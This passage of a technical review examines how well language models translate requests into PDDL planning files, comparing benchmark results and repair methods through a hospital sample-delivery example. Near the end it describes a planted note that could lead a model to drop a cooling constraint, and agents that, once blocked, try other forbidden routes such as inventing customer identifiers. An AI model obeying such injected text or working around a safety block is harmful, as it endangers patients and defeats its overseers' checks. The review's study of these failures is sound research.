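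They also varied the wording of the descriptions. The most formal ones translated PDDL almost word for word, listing each action's preconditions and effects. The middle level gave the same rules in more ordinary sentences. The natural descriptions left out what a human reader would infer. For instance, they might include the rule that the arm can move only the top block of a stack, but no definition of a clear block. GPT-4o drafted these natural descriptions and the researchers checked them, so they only approximate how people would phrase a request.

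Each entry below gives the number of solvable formalizations out of 100, followed by the number that led to a correct plan. The language models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write out long reasoning before they answer.

| Domain and language model | Close to PDDL | Ordinary sentences | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, GPT-4o | 89 / 89 | 77 / 67 | 64 / 60 |
| Blocksworld, o3-mini | 94 / 94 | 82 / 70 | 79 / 68 |
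| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 84 / 84 | 76 / 75 | 83 / 81 |
| Logistics, GPT-4o | 33 / 13 | 34 / 13 | 20 / 2 |
| Logistics, o3-mini | 55 / 47 | 51 / 39 | 43 / 7 |
| Logistics, DeepSeek-R1 | 64 / 64 | 73 / 73 | 51 / 9 |

The figures for DeepSeek-R1 in Logistics seem to me the most troubling for a hospital, because nurses will not list preconditions and effects when they ask for something. When the description was close to PDDL, every solvable formalization gave a correct plan. With natural descriptions, 51 formalizations were still solvable, but 42 of them gave a wrong plan. A natural description leaves gaps, and a language model can fill them with rules that are consistent enough for a planner to use but don't match the real domain.

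The claim that large language models formalize well is based mostly on results from Blocksworld. In Barman, which has 12 actions, GPT-4o and o3-mini produced no correct plans when they wrote the formal model. DeepSeek-R1 produced two that way, but 22 out of 100 when it wrote plans directly. Even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote no solvable files for Blocksworld or Logistics.

Formalizing did have a clear advantage when Blocksworld had misleading names. GPT-4o found no correct plans on its own, but 70 of its 100 formalizations led to a correct plan. A model can copy a rule about "attack" and "harmony" into PDDL without working out what the rule implies for a long sequence of actions. However, the problem descriptions were all of the kind closest to PDDL, which leaves the model the least to fill in.

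Huang and Zhang also examined samples of 20 failures by hand. For GPT-4o on natural descriptions of Blocksworld, 18 of the 20 had errors in the problem file and only two had errors in the domain file. Wrong facts in the starting state or the goal were common. The number of problem-file errors is surprising because describing one arrangement of blocks looks easier than defining the actions. In Logistics, all 20 failures had errors in the domain file and 19 also had errors in the problem file.

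### Why GPT-4o scored so differently

GPT-4o wrote correct problem files for 24.8% of Planetarium's descriptions, but its formalizations led to correct plans for 60% to 89% of Huang and Zhang's Blocksworld problems. The two results are compatible because the Planetarium figure measures whether the problem files were correct, while Huang and Zhang's measures whether the resulting plans were.

In Planetarium, the language model had to fit its problem file to a domain file it hadn't written. In Huang and Zhang's test, it wrote both files, so adding types, the mistake that lowered many scores in Planetarium, was harmless as long as the model added them to both. A hospital that keeps one domain file for its robot and asks for a new problem file for each errand has the same setup as Planetarium.

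Planetarium also requires the whole file to be right. More than half of its Blocksworld problems have between 41 and 60 facts. If a language model got each of 50 facts right with 98% probability, and its errors were independent, it would write only 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the files without a mistake. Many single mistakes, such as a wrong fact about a block that nobody has to move, would make no difference to the plan and so would not affect Huang and Zhang's score.

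Checking one plan against the correct files can also miss mistakes that matter. If a language model omits the cool-box constraint but the planner happens to use the box, the plan is still valid for the correct files, and the formalization passes. The equivalence test avoids this problem because it compares all the goal states. But Planetarium covers only basic goals about the final state, so it cannot test whether a language model included the requirement to keep the sample cold on the way.

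## 2025 to 2026: stronger language models and the errors that remain

GPT-4 solved about a third of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems, which have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. In the 2026 version of their study, Corrêa and colleagues gave newer language models Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, some with plans of more than 1,000 steps. Across eight domains, the best language model solved more tasks than the winners of the most recent International Planning Competition.

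### Language models against the best planners

Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks for each of the eight domains from the 2023 competition, to reduce the risk that a language model had seen them in training. Each language model received the domain file, the problem file, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but could not use tools. VAL checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes per task.

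The researchers then repeated the test with random strings in place of all names, which makes no difference to a planner. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360:

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
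| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Earlier language models failed almost completely when new names replaced the familiar words in a planning problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer problems after the renaming, so the claim that language models cannot plan without familiar words no longer holds for the strongest models.

In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognized the domain behind the random strings. For instance, it identified the puzzle game Sokoban from its rules about pushing boxes on a grid. It did this in four of the eight domains, and memories of similar tasks may have helped it there. But in the four domains it never recognized, Gemini still solved 134 tasks, compared with 141 under the ordinary names.

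Results also differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions, and solved all 45 tasks in one such domain, Spanner. In Rovers it solved 16, less than half of LAMA's 34. The language models also need far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

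A valid plan of any length counted as a success. Corrêa and colleagues say that planners still have a decisive advantage in finding a shortest plan, but they did not measure this.

For the nurse, the most important feature of the test is that every language model received a correct formal task. VAL then judged the plans against the same two files. The results show that a language model can now do much of a planner's job, but not whether it can work out what the task should be. If the problem file omits the cool box, a better planner is more likely to find a plan that satisfies the file, but that plan will be for the wrong errand.

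### Agents that work from English

People seldom attach a PDDL file when they give a software assistant a task. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave the language model 50 tasks, described only in English, from five domains. One domain is a hospital, where patients need suitable wards and beds are dirty after someone leaves. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions from PDDL files, and the researchers checked them by hand. The researchers used VAL to check the results against the hidden PDDL files, so the test, like PlanBench, assumes that each file contains the right goal.

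In one condition, the language model read the description and wrote a complete plan. In the other, it acted as an agent, a program that calls tools one at a time. Some tools let it read about the task or look at the current state, and another performed an action. An impossible action ended the attempt, because in a real hospital it might be dangerous. The table gives each language model's best result on the 40 solvable tasks:

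| Language model | Writes a complete plan | Acts step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% |

The agents could have done at least as well as the plan writers, because four tool calls were enough to retrieve the full description, and an agent could then have written and carried out the same plan. Their instructions advised them to check the current state when unsure, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. An impossible action ended 84% of the failed attempts. Adding a second copy of the language model to criticize each proposed action did not help, since it read the same history and could not check the state either.

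These language models are old and none writes long reasoning before it answers, so the percentages don't show how well current agents perform. Unlike Corrêa and colleagues' comparison, the study included tasks with no solution. There were ten among the 50, some of them unsolvable because, for example, the destination city had no truck. Across all methods, the language models identified these tasks as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts.

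A language model that fails to recognize an impossible task can also leave a wrong specification unnoticed. When a planner finds no plan, its failure can alert users to a mistake in the problem file, such as a missing link to ward B. If a language model writes a plan anyway, users lose this warning. VAL would still reject the plan, but the rejection would look like an ordinary planning error rather than a reason to check the file.

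Of the complete plans that succeeded in the study, 83% were as short as possible. This is limited evidence on shortest plans, because many of the tasks were small and the figure excludes tasks that the language models failed.

Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* after testing several language models, and they later revised the tests to include newer ones. On average, a plan contained only 3.55 allowed actions before the first mistake, while the shortest valid plans averaged 9.47 actions. Of the invalid plans, 58.3% broke a rule with their first action. In one example, the language model Gemma 4 26B had to pick up a block and put it on another, but its plan began by picking up a block that was not on the table.

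Armony and colleagues found no clear evidence that language models track the state while writing a plan. But they averaged over several models, so their result doesn't show whether the best ones do. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, GPT-5 wrote a 1,729-step plan that VAL accepted. It is hard to see how GPT-5 could have done this without tracking the state in some form, even if many of the steps followed a pattern.

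### Problem files from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7

GPT-4o's score of 24.8% on Planetarium is out of date as well. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested much stronger language models on the same kind of translation. Their system receives a request in English and a correct domain file, and a language model writes the problem file. The system then applies four checks:

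1. A parser tests the syntax.
2. Another program compares the problem file with the domain file. It looks for undeclared objects, unknown facts and wrong types.
3. A planner searches for a plan, and VAL checks any plan it finds.
4. A language model acts as a critic. It reads the request and both files and judges whether the problem file describes the right task.

If the file fails any check, the language model receives the errors and revises it, up to three attempts total. The system accepts a file only if it passes every check. Afterwards, the researchers compared the final files with correct ones, which the system never had access to.

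They used Planetarium's equivalence test for its own domains and a stricter comparison elsewhere. The stricter comparison requires the objects, starting facts, goal and any quantity to be minimized to be identical once the objects have matching names. It rejects some correct files. For example, it would reject the shortened goal `(on b a)` from the two-block example, even though the omitted facts follow from that goal.

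Each run had about 60 tasks. The entries below give the percentage of files that the system accepted, followed by the percentage that matched the correct file:

| Test and language model | No worked example | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Planetarium, GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0 / 26.7 | 58.3 / 41.7 |
| Planetarium, GPT-5.5 | 100 / 93.2 | 98.3 / 98.3 |
| Planetarium, Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
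| Three other domains, GPT-4.1-mini | 41.7 / 56.7 | 48.3 / 65.0 |
| Three other domains, GPT-5.5 | 100 / 66.7 | 100 / 98.3 |
| Three other domains, Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.2 / 61.0 | 100 / 66.7 |
| Time and quantities, GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0 / 0 | 73.3 / 6.7 |
| Time and quantities, GPT-5.5 | 98.3 / 6.7 | 96.7 / 13.3 |
| Time and quantities, Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.3 / 25.0 | 100 / 21.7 |

The first three rows use the equivalence test, and the others use the strict comparison.

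On Planetarium, GPT-5.5 scored 93.2% on its first attempt, compared with 18.3% for GPT-4.1-mini, so the repair loop does not explain the large improvement. The comparison with GPT-4o's score is less exact because Rosa and colleagues' tasks in these domains were small, averaging only 13 starting facts.

A perfect score on 60 tasks also doesn't rule out occasional errors. If Claude Opus 4.7 got one file in 20 wrong, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of getting all 60 right. A planner for a hospital robot that runs hundreds of errands a week would need to be tested on many more tasks.

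When GPT-5.5 was given no worked example, the system accepted all 59 of its files from the tasks that finished, but only 55 were equivalent to the correct ones. Because the system rejected none, its approval did not raise the chance that a file was correct, which was 93.2% both before and after the checks. A user could trust an accepted file from GPT-5.5 more than one from GPT-4o, but only because GPT-5.5 writes better files.

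### Times, quantities and the missing objective

The last three rows of the table are harder to interpret. Their tasks come from six versions of older competition domains, with either actions that take time or quantities such as fuel. Specifying a safe temperature for the blood sample would require features like these. The system accepted nearly all the files from the two stronger language models, but at most a quarter matched the correct files.

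The other three quarters did not necessarily describe the wrong task. On Planetarium without a worked example, all of Claude Opus 4.7's files were equivalent to the correct ones, but 23.3% failed the strict comparison. In the three other domains, a single worked example raised GPT-5.5's strict score from 66.7% to 98.3%, which suggests that many mismatches there came from conventions that the example made clear.

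Some mismatches are real mistakes, though. In one request, a rover had to collect a soil sample, send its results to a lander and recharge as few times as possible. GPT-4.1-mini's problem file had the right sampling goal but left out the instruction to minimize recharging. A planner could solve the file, VAL accepted the plan, and the critic approved the file. Nobody knows how many of the stronger language models' mismatches are of this kind, because Rosa and colleagues did not sort them by hand. They suggest testing whether plans made for one file also work for the other, which would separate some harmless differences from serious ones. In the rover example, a wasteful plan would still pass this test unless someone also compared the number of recharges.

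### A critic that reads the request

Unlike VAL, the critic reads the request, so the argument about Ann and Ben does not apply to it, and it could tell a right problem file from a wrong one. If Ben's message mentions a test that needs an unchilled sample, a critic could detect that the cool-box constraint contradicts that requirement.

In practice, GPT-4.1-mini was a poor critic. Rosa and colleagues read 24 problem files themselves and compared their judgments with the critic's:

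| Human judgment | Critic accepted | Critic rejected |
|---|---|---|
| File fits the request | 9 | 8 |
| File does not fit | 3 | 4 |

The critic agreed with the researchers on 13 files, which is little better than chance. In one of its mistakes, it called a file contradictory for describing a crate as both "clear" and "on" another crate. But "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate, so the file was correct.

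The researchers had told the critic to accept a file if it passed all the automatic checks, unless the critic found a specific contradiction or omission. This avoids endless objections but also makes the critic rely on checks that don't depend on the request. The 24 files came only from GPT-4.1-mini, so the result may not hold for stronger critics. With GPT-5.5, the critic still accepted the four Planetarium files that failed the equivalence test.

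A poor critic can also introduce errors into correct files. In the three other domains, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that matched the correct file exactly, apart from names, fell from 66.7% in the first drafts to 56.7% after the repair loop. In the hospital, a similar loop could flag a correct fact in a problem file as an error and keep revising the file until it describes a different errand.

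Rosa and colleagues also point out that most of their requests were close to PDDL. Many were generated from the correct files with templates, so the text contained nearly every necessary fact. A nurse's request leaves out much more. In Huang and Zhang's tests, more natural descriptions sharply reduced the number of correct plans for Logistics. Without the same comparison for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, their high scores show that the models reliably copy stated facts into PDDL, but not that they correctly fill in missing ones.

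### Writing the domain file

All these problem files depended on a domain file that somebody had already written correctly. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu tested whether language models could write that file. They ran nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, on Text2World, a collection of about 100 domains with English descriptions. They compared three methods, which differed in how much of the file the model wrote at once. Each method allowed up to three rounds of correction after a program found syntax or type errors.

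With these corrections, the three methods produced usable files in 87% to 93% of cases on average. The scores for preconditions were much lower, at 57% to 64%. The measure here is F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of the preconditions in the file that belong there, and recall is the share of the correct preconditions that the file contains:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

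A file has low precision when it contains needless preconditions, such as the key for the hospital lift, and low recall when it omits necessary ones, such as the unlocked ward door. A single F1 score does not show which error was more common.

Unusable files seem to count as zero in these averages. Leaving them out would raise the precondition scores to between 66% and 69%, which is still low for a file the robot would use on every errand. Effects scored somewhat higher. Tantakoun and colleagues think this is because descriptions usually state what an action does but often leave its conditions implicit. The correction rounds could not supply these conditions, because the program checked only for errors in form.

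Comparing domain files with a reference may be too strict, since two files can use different preconditions and still permit the same plans. The comparison also does not include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so domain files may have improved as much as problem files.

The test also gave the language models descriptions of every kind of fact and action, which made it easier. *PDDLCoder* (2026) criticizes Text2World for supplying the facts and for not checking whether the resulting plans would work. It proposes a harder test, in which the language model receives a general description, the action names, the objects, the starting state and the goal. The model must infer the actions' preconditions and effects, and a simulator tests the plan.

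### One language model writes the model and the property

Language models can also write the model and the property for a model checker. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5 write both. The language model received an English description of a PlanBench problem with a plan that might be wrong. It had to produce:

- a Kripke structure, which lists the possible states, the starting states, the permitted transitions and the facts true in each state
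- a formula in LTL, usually of the form "eventually, the goal holds"

A variable called "stage" made the actions happen in the plan's order. The model checker NuSMV then decided whether the property held, and the researchers compared its verdict with the known answer. If NuSMV could not read the input, they recorded the result as unknown and left it out of the scores. They also asked the same language models to judge the plans directly:

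| Method | Unknown | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 51.48% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 80.37% | 79.95% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 96.30% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% |

Precision is the share of plans judged valid that actually were valid, and recall is the share of valid plans that the method recognized. GPT-5 with NuSMV had a precision of 99.44% and a recall of 93.34%, which gives the F1 of 96.3%. If the unknown cases counted as wrong, its accuracy would fall to about 89%.

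Both language models therefore did better without the model checker. Ramani and colleagues still prefer the formal method because a language model's direct answer has no formal guarantee. They are right about the last step, since NuSMV applies fixed rules and a person can inspect the files it used. But the guarantee covers only those files, all of which GPT-5 wrote.

The F1 score measures whether the final yes or no was right. A wrong formalization can still produce the right answer, for instance if GPT-5 leaves the cool-box requirement out of the property but the nurse's plan uses the box anyway. Ramani and colleagues noticed that some of GPT-5's models passed verification without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do, but did not count how many.

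The property is usually written as "eventually, the goal holds", which is true if the goal holds at any moment. A plan in which a robot unloads the sample at ward B, picks it up again and drives off satisfies this property, but VAL would reject the plan because the sample is not on the ward at the end. A language model could avoid this by requiring the goal to hold at the last stage. We could not tell from NuSMV's verdicts whether it had done so unless the test included a plan that reaches the goal and then undoes it.

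De Millo and colleagues' warning about independent origins applies here too, because the model and the property come from the same reading of the same text. GPT-5 was also very good at judging the plans directly, so it may sometimes have worked out the answer first and then written files that agreed with it. The experiment does not show whether this happened.

### Is specification still the bottleneck?

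In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. Their main reason is sound, and is essentially the argument from the checker's inputs. They also found that more studies were mainly about verification (15) than specification (eight).

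The numerical part of their case is weaker. The survey's main figure, that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL are semantically correct, comes from Planetarium's 2024 results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have since scored above 93% on smaller samples from the same benchmark.

Dantas and colleagues were themselves cautious about the figure. They rated nine main claims using GRADE, a medical system for judging how far people can trust a body of evidence. They gave the PDDL claim "Very Low", the lowest of four levels, because it rests on one benchmark with a few narrow domains. That rating means further studies are likely to find a substantially different number, as Rosa and colleagues did.

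Six of the other claims also received "Very Low", and none received "High". These ratings may be too high, because the survey started every claim at "High" and then deducted levels, whereas GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low". One of the two claims rated "Moderate" is that language models write temporal logic with correct syntax more than 90% of the time, but syntax is not the difficult part.

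For temporal logic, which the cool-box constraint requires, the survey cites results from NL2Spec, a 2023 tool. Between 44.4% and 86.11% of its formulas were semantically correct, depending on how it resolved ambiguities in the request. This evidence is also old, and it comes from studies of translation in general, not of plans by agents. Three of the survey's authors repeated the screening in September 2026, and all three judged that three of these translation papers did not meet the survey's criteria. They also found 11 relevant papers that the survey had missed.

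The claim that specification is the bottleneck is therefore still plausible, but too broad. The best language models now make few mistakes when the request is short and explicit, the domain file is correct, and the goal concerns only the final state. Their accuracy is much less certain for domain files, requirements that apply throughout the plan, quantities, and incomplete requests. The survey found no study with an error rate below 10% in open-ended domains, and the new Planetarium scores do not change that, because Planetarium's domains are narrow.

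Specification may not be the only bottleneck, either. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), Sah and colleagues used a program to block forbidden actions by agents that handle customer transactions. The program stopped up to 94% of these actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, they often tried other forbidden routes, such as inventing a customer's identifier. The study suggests that a correct rule can prevent harm without helping the agent complete its task, though it used two fairly small language models and nobody has replicated its exact figures.

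Almost none of this research involves people who try to deceive the system. Of the seven verification and enforcement systems the survey compared, only one had an explicit test against attackers. Dantas and colleagues found no adversarial tests of a whole pipeline, from the request to the robot's actions. The translation step is an obvious target. Suppose the robot's software reads a free-text note attached to the blood sample, and someone has written that samples for ward B no longer need cooling. The note might cause a language model to leave out the cool-box constraint. The planner, VAL and the monitor would then all work correctly, but with the attacker's version of the errand.

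The survey recommends that researchers attack complete pipelines to look for such weaknesses. It also proposes formally verified translators from English into specifications. The argument of De Millo and colleagues limits what such translators could achieve, because proving one correct would require a formal statement of what the English request means.

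## 2023 to 2026: correcting the model from execution and test plans

Much of what a language model writes in a domain file describes the world rather than what anyone wants, so it can be tested. If the file says that the hospital lift requires a key, someone can press the button without one and see whether the lift comes. Since 2023, researchers have been automating such checks. The language model corrects its formalization using a planner's error messages, the results of actions tried in a simulator, or example plans labelled as good or bad.

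### Errors reported by a planner

Feedback from the planner takes the least extra computation, because the system has to run the planner anyway. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this feedback to repair problem files. A validator looks for errors in form, and then the planner, Fast Downward, searches for a plan. If either step fails, the system turns the error log into an instruction for a small edit, and the language model revises the file. The loop stops when the planner finds a plan, or after five rounds.

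Their typical case is a delivery task in which the language model omits a connection between two locations. In the hospital, this could be the link from the corridor to ward B. When the search fails, the language model adds the missing link, and the robot can set off.

The repair never starts if the file names the wrong ward or lacks the cool-box constraint, because the planner can solve such files. Even when the planner fails, the failure doesn't determine which repair is right. Instead of adding the link, the language model could change the goal to the corridor, and the planner could solve that version too. Jiang and colleagues instruct the language model to preserve the meaning of the task, but nothing in the loop checks whether it did. And if builders have closed the way to ward B, the original file was correct and adding the link introduces an error.

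Their training method has the same gap. They trained language models to prefer a correct problem file to a damaged copy, but used only damaged copies that were unsolvable or led to a much worse plan. If wards B and D both open off the corridor, a file with the wrong ward leads to an equally short plan, so they would not have used it as a bad example.

Most of the improvement came from training on correct files. For Llama 3.1 8B, this training raised the share of parseable files that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%, and the repair loop added another 0.6 percentage points. The loop added 1.7 to 7.9 points for the other three language models. The largest gain, for GPT-OSS-20B, only made up for the harm training had done to that model.

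With a repair loop, more files can also pass the checks without more of them being correct. Rosa and colleagues saw this with GPT-4.1-mini on one set of tasks from Blocksworld, Gripper and Floortile. Over the repair rounds, the share of files that passed all the checks rose from 64.9% to 77.2%, while the share equivalent to the correct file stayed at 84.2%. The loop did help on Planetarium's own tasks.

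Domain files are harder to repair this way. *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models* (2024) describes giving GPT-4 up to 15 rounds to correct its own domain files. Planners could use the resulting files in simple domains, but according to the paper, the plans are not guaranteed to be semantically correct unless a person steps in.

An experiment in *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning* (Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) suggests how many errors a planner would miss. The researchers took correct domain files for 15 environments and deleted one precondition or effect at random. On average, the planner failed to find a plan in only 14% of cases, and in about 30% after three deletions.

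Mahdavi and colleagues present these figures as evidence that domain files are fragile, and they point out that a failed search gives the language model no information about where the error is. But the other 86% of cases seem at least as worrying, because the planner still returned a plan and a loop based on planner errors would have had nothing to repair. In a domain like the hospital's, deleting a precondition can only make more plans possible. Some of the returned plans may also have been valid in the original domain, but the experiment did not count these.

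### Comparing the model with the environment

Mahdavi and colleagues therefore had the language model learn from the environment. They assumed that the system has the names of the objects and actions and can check whether an action is possible in the current state. They used this to generate random sequences of possible actions, which they called exploration walks.

To generate a walk in the environment, the system tests every action, picks one of the possible ones at random, performs it and repeats. It then checks whether the language model's draft would also permit the whole sequence. For the opposite comparison, it generates walks from the draft and tries them in the environment. Let *a* be the share of the environment's walks that the draft permits, and *b* the share of the draft's walks that work in the environment, both averaged over walks of different lengths. The score is their harmonic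 mean:

score = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. A draft with no preconditions, for example, would permit every walk from the environment, so *a* would be 1. If almost none of the draft's own walks worked, *b* would be near zero and so would the harmonic mean, but an ordinary average would still be at least 0.5.

The hospital's door and lift show why both directions matter. In this example, the draft makes both earlier mistakes, omitting the ward door and requiring a key the lift doesn't need, and the real door is locked. The example covers only the robot's movements, in walks of one or two steps from the laboratory.

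In the real hospital, the robot first moves to the corridor or the lift, with equal probability, and can then only go back. The draft allows the corridor walks but not the lift walks, so *a* is 50%. In the draft, the robot always moves first to the corridor, which works in reality. It then goes back to the laboratory or through the locked door, so half of the two-step walks fail in reality. Averaged over the two lengths, *b* is 75%.

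| Draft | Hospital walks that the draft permits (*a*) | Draft's walks that work in the hospital (*b*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Door corrected, lift still needs a key | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Lift corrected, door still missing | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| Both corrected | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, everything the draft permits also works in the hospital, so a monitor would detect no error in the draft. The needless key shows up only in the walks that start from the hospital, because these include actions the draft forbids.

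Mahdavi and colleagues use the score to choose between drafts. GPT-4 writes several problem files, then several domain files for each one. The system keeps the domain file with the highest score, adds feedback from the walks to the prompt, and has GPT-4 write improved versions. Across ten domains, this method solved 66% of the tasks on average, compared with 34% for GPT-4's files without refinement and 29% when GPT-4 wrote the plans itself. The average score rose from 0.53 to 0.84.

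These gains came without the human corrections that Guan and colleagues had needed a year earlier. But the walks test only whether actions are possible, so they reveal an error in an action's effects only if it changes what the robot can do later. In the hospital domain, no action has `in-cool-box` as a precondition. If a language model mistakenly wrote that `load-tray` puts the sample in the cool box, every walk would turn out the same in the draft and in the hospital, and the score could reach 100%. A planner could then choose the tray, and VAL would report that the plan satisfies the cool-box constraint.

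Walks also contain no information about the goal. Mahdavi and colleagues assume that the environment can report whether a plan has achieved the task. That is easy in their experiments, because each environment is a PDDL file with the right goal in it. A robot in a hospital corridor gets no such report. If the problem file wrongly gives ward D as the sample's destination, the robot cannot discover the error by exploring the building.

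### Actions that cannot be undone

Even without the lift, the hospital domain has 15 conceivable actions for one sample and three places: three ways to load the box, three to load the tray, three to unload and six to move. Most are impossible at any given moment. A simulator can test all 15 in a fraction of a second, restoring the previous state after each one. A real robot would have to attempt them, and somebody would have to put everything back after each success.

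Some attempts cannot be undone. A random walk might leave a patient's blood sample in a warm corridor for an hour, and the laboratory would have to ask for another. Pressing the lift button is harmless by comparison, but a program that picks actions at random cannot tell the two apart. The hospital could use empty tubes and explore at night, or have a person approve the list of actions. Either precaution makes exploration safer but leaves parts of the model untested.

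Exploring in a simulator avoids the damage, but the simulator is then a second model of the hospital. If its builder also believed that the lift needs a key, the simulator will contain the same error as the draft, and exploring it won't reveal the mistake. Mahdavi and colleagues say their method could work for physical robots whose perception and control are accurate enough, but they tested it only in PDDL environments, where a failed action does no damage.

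### Repair from test plans

A person who knows the hospital can supply the evidence by writing test plans, without sending the robot anywhere. A positive test plan should work and reach the goal, while a negative one should fail at a particular step. A repair program then searches for changes to the domain file that give every test plan the right outcome. Each change adds or removes one precondition or effect.

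Take the draft with the lift key, and suppose an engineer supplies this positive plan:

```
1. load-cool-box s1 lab
2. take-lift lab ward-b
3. unload s1 ward-b
```

The test plan fails at step 2 because the robot has no key. Removing the precondition `has-key` from `take-lift` would make the plan succeed. So would adding `has-key` to the effects of `load-cool-box`, as if the robot found a key in the box. Each repair needs only one change to the model.

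*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) compares language models with an older repair program that ignores the meaning of names. The older program finds the smallest set of changes that satisfies all the tests. If several sets are equally small, it returns an arbitrary one, so it might put the key in the cool box. A language model can use the words "key", "lift" and "cool box" to choose the sensible repair.

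The benchmark consists of 12 planning domains into which researchers had inserted random errors. The F1 score measures how closely the proposed changes match the correct repair. Some language models saw only the faulty domain file, and some also saw the test plans:

| Method | F1 | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Older repair program | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, domain file only | 0.38 | 0.27 |
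| GLM 5.2, domain file only | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| GLM 5.2, with test plans | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with test plans | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The older program passes every test by design, but it usually misses part of the real repair. GLM 5.2 came much closer to the real repair but failed 18% of the tests on average. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher conclude that current open-weight language models, which anyone can download, cannot reliably solve the repair problem on their own, because a solution has to pass every test.

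DeepSeek V4 Pro's failures were concentrated in one domain, Thoughtful, where it passed only 6% of the tests. To average 92% over all 12 domains, it must have passed at least 99% in the other 11. A hospital could also detect a failed repair by using a program like VAL to run the test plans on the repaired file. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest combining the two methods, with the language model ranking the possible repairs and the older program enforcing the tests, but they have not built this yet.

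GLM 5.2 got its highest F1 without seeing any test plans, so it was inferring from the names what the file's author had probably meant, rather than learning from evidence about the domain. This works well if the domain follows common sense or was in the language model's training data, which is possible here because the benchmark is public. It would work less well for a hospital where the lift does need a key. The study left out one domain with deliberately misleading names, so it does not show how well the language models would handle an unusual domain.

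A model can also pass all the tests and still be wrong. Suppose the engineer adds a negative plan that should fail when the robot tries to go from the corridor to ward B, because the door is locked. The hospital domain has no facts about doors, and the repair methods in this study are not allowed to add new kinds of fact, so they cannot make the right repair. They can, however, delete from `move` the effect that the robot arrives at its destination. The robot is then not in the corridor when the last step is due, and the plan fails at the intended step. The positive plan still succeeds because it uses the lift. Both tests pass, even though `move` never gets the robot to its destination. A second positive plan that uses the corridor would expose this error.

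Test plans can reflect the purpose of the person who labels them, while feedback from the environment cannot. Ann, the nurse who needs her sample cold, could mark a plan that uses the open tray as negative. In this form of repair, however, a negative plan has to fail because some action is impossible. The program would have to change the model so that the robot can't use the tray, although the real robot can. Ann's samples would then arrive cold, but so would Ben's, and his test needs an unchilled sample. Ann's objection belongs in the specification for her errand. Methods for testing specifications are a separate line of work.

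### Plans made before the facts are in

So far, the language model has had a full description of the starting state. But a robot new to the hospital may not know which corridors connect or which doors are open. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) describes one way to handle this, in which the language model revises the files as the robot moves around. The prompt tells the model to add only what has appeared in the observations, except that it may assume there is a room behind a closed door.

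*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares this cautious approach with a bolder one, which fills in the missing facts with guesses, plans all the way to the goal, and revises its files only when an action fails. In the blood sample example, the cautious robot would drive to the corridor and look at the ward door, while the bold robot would assume that the door is open and plan the whole delivery.

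One of the two test environments is a set of 100 problems in which an agent must fetch a coin from a named room, one of nine, without knowing how the rooms connect. In some runs, the bold version also received statistics, for example that one room lies west of another 83% of the time. The second environment involves moving household objects between rooms, where common sense helps in guessing where things are. Both versions solved similar numbers of problems. With the statistics, the bold version needed around 40% fewer calls to the language model but had more failed attempts. Without the statistics, its guesses were mostly wrong and it saved few calls.

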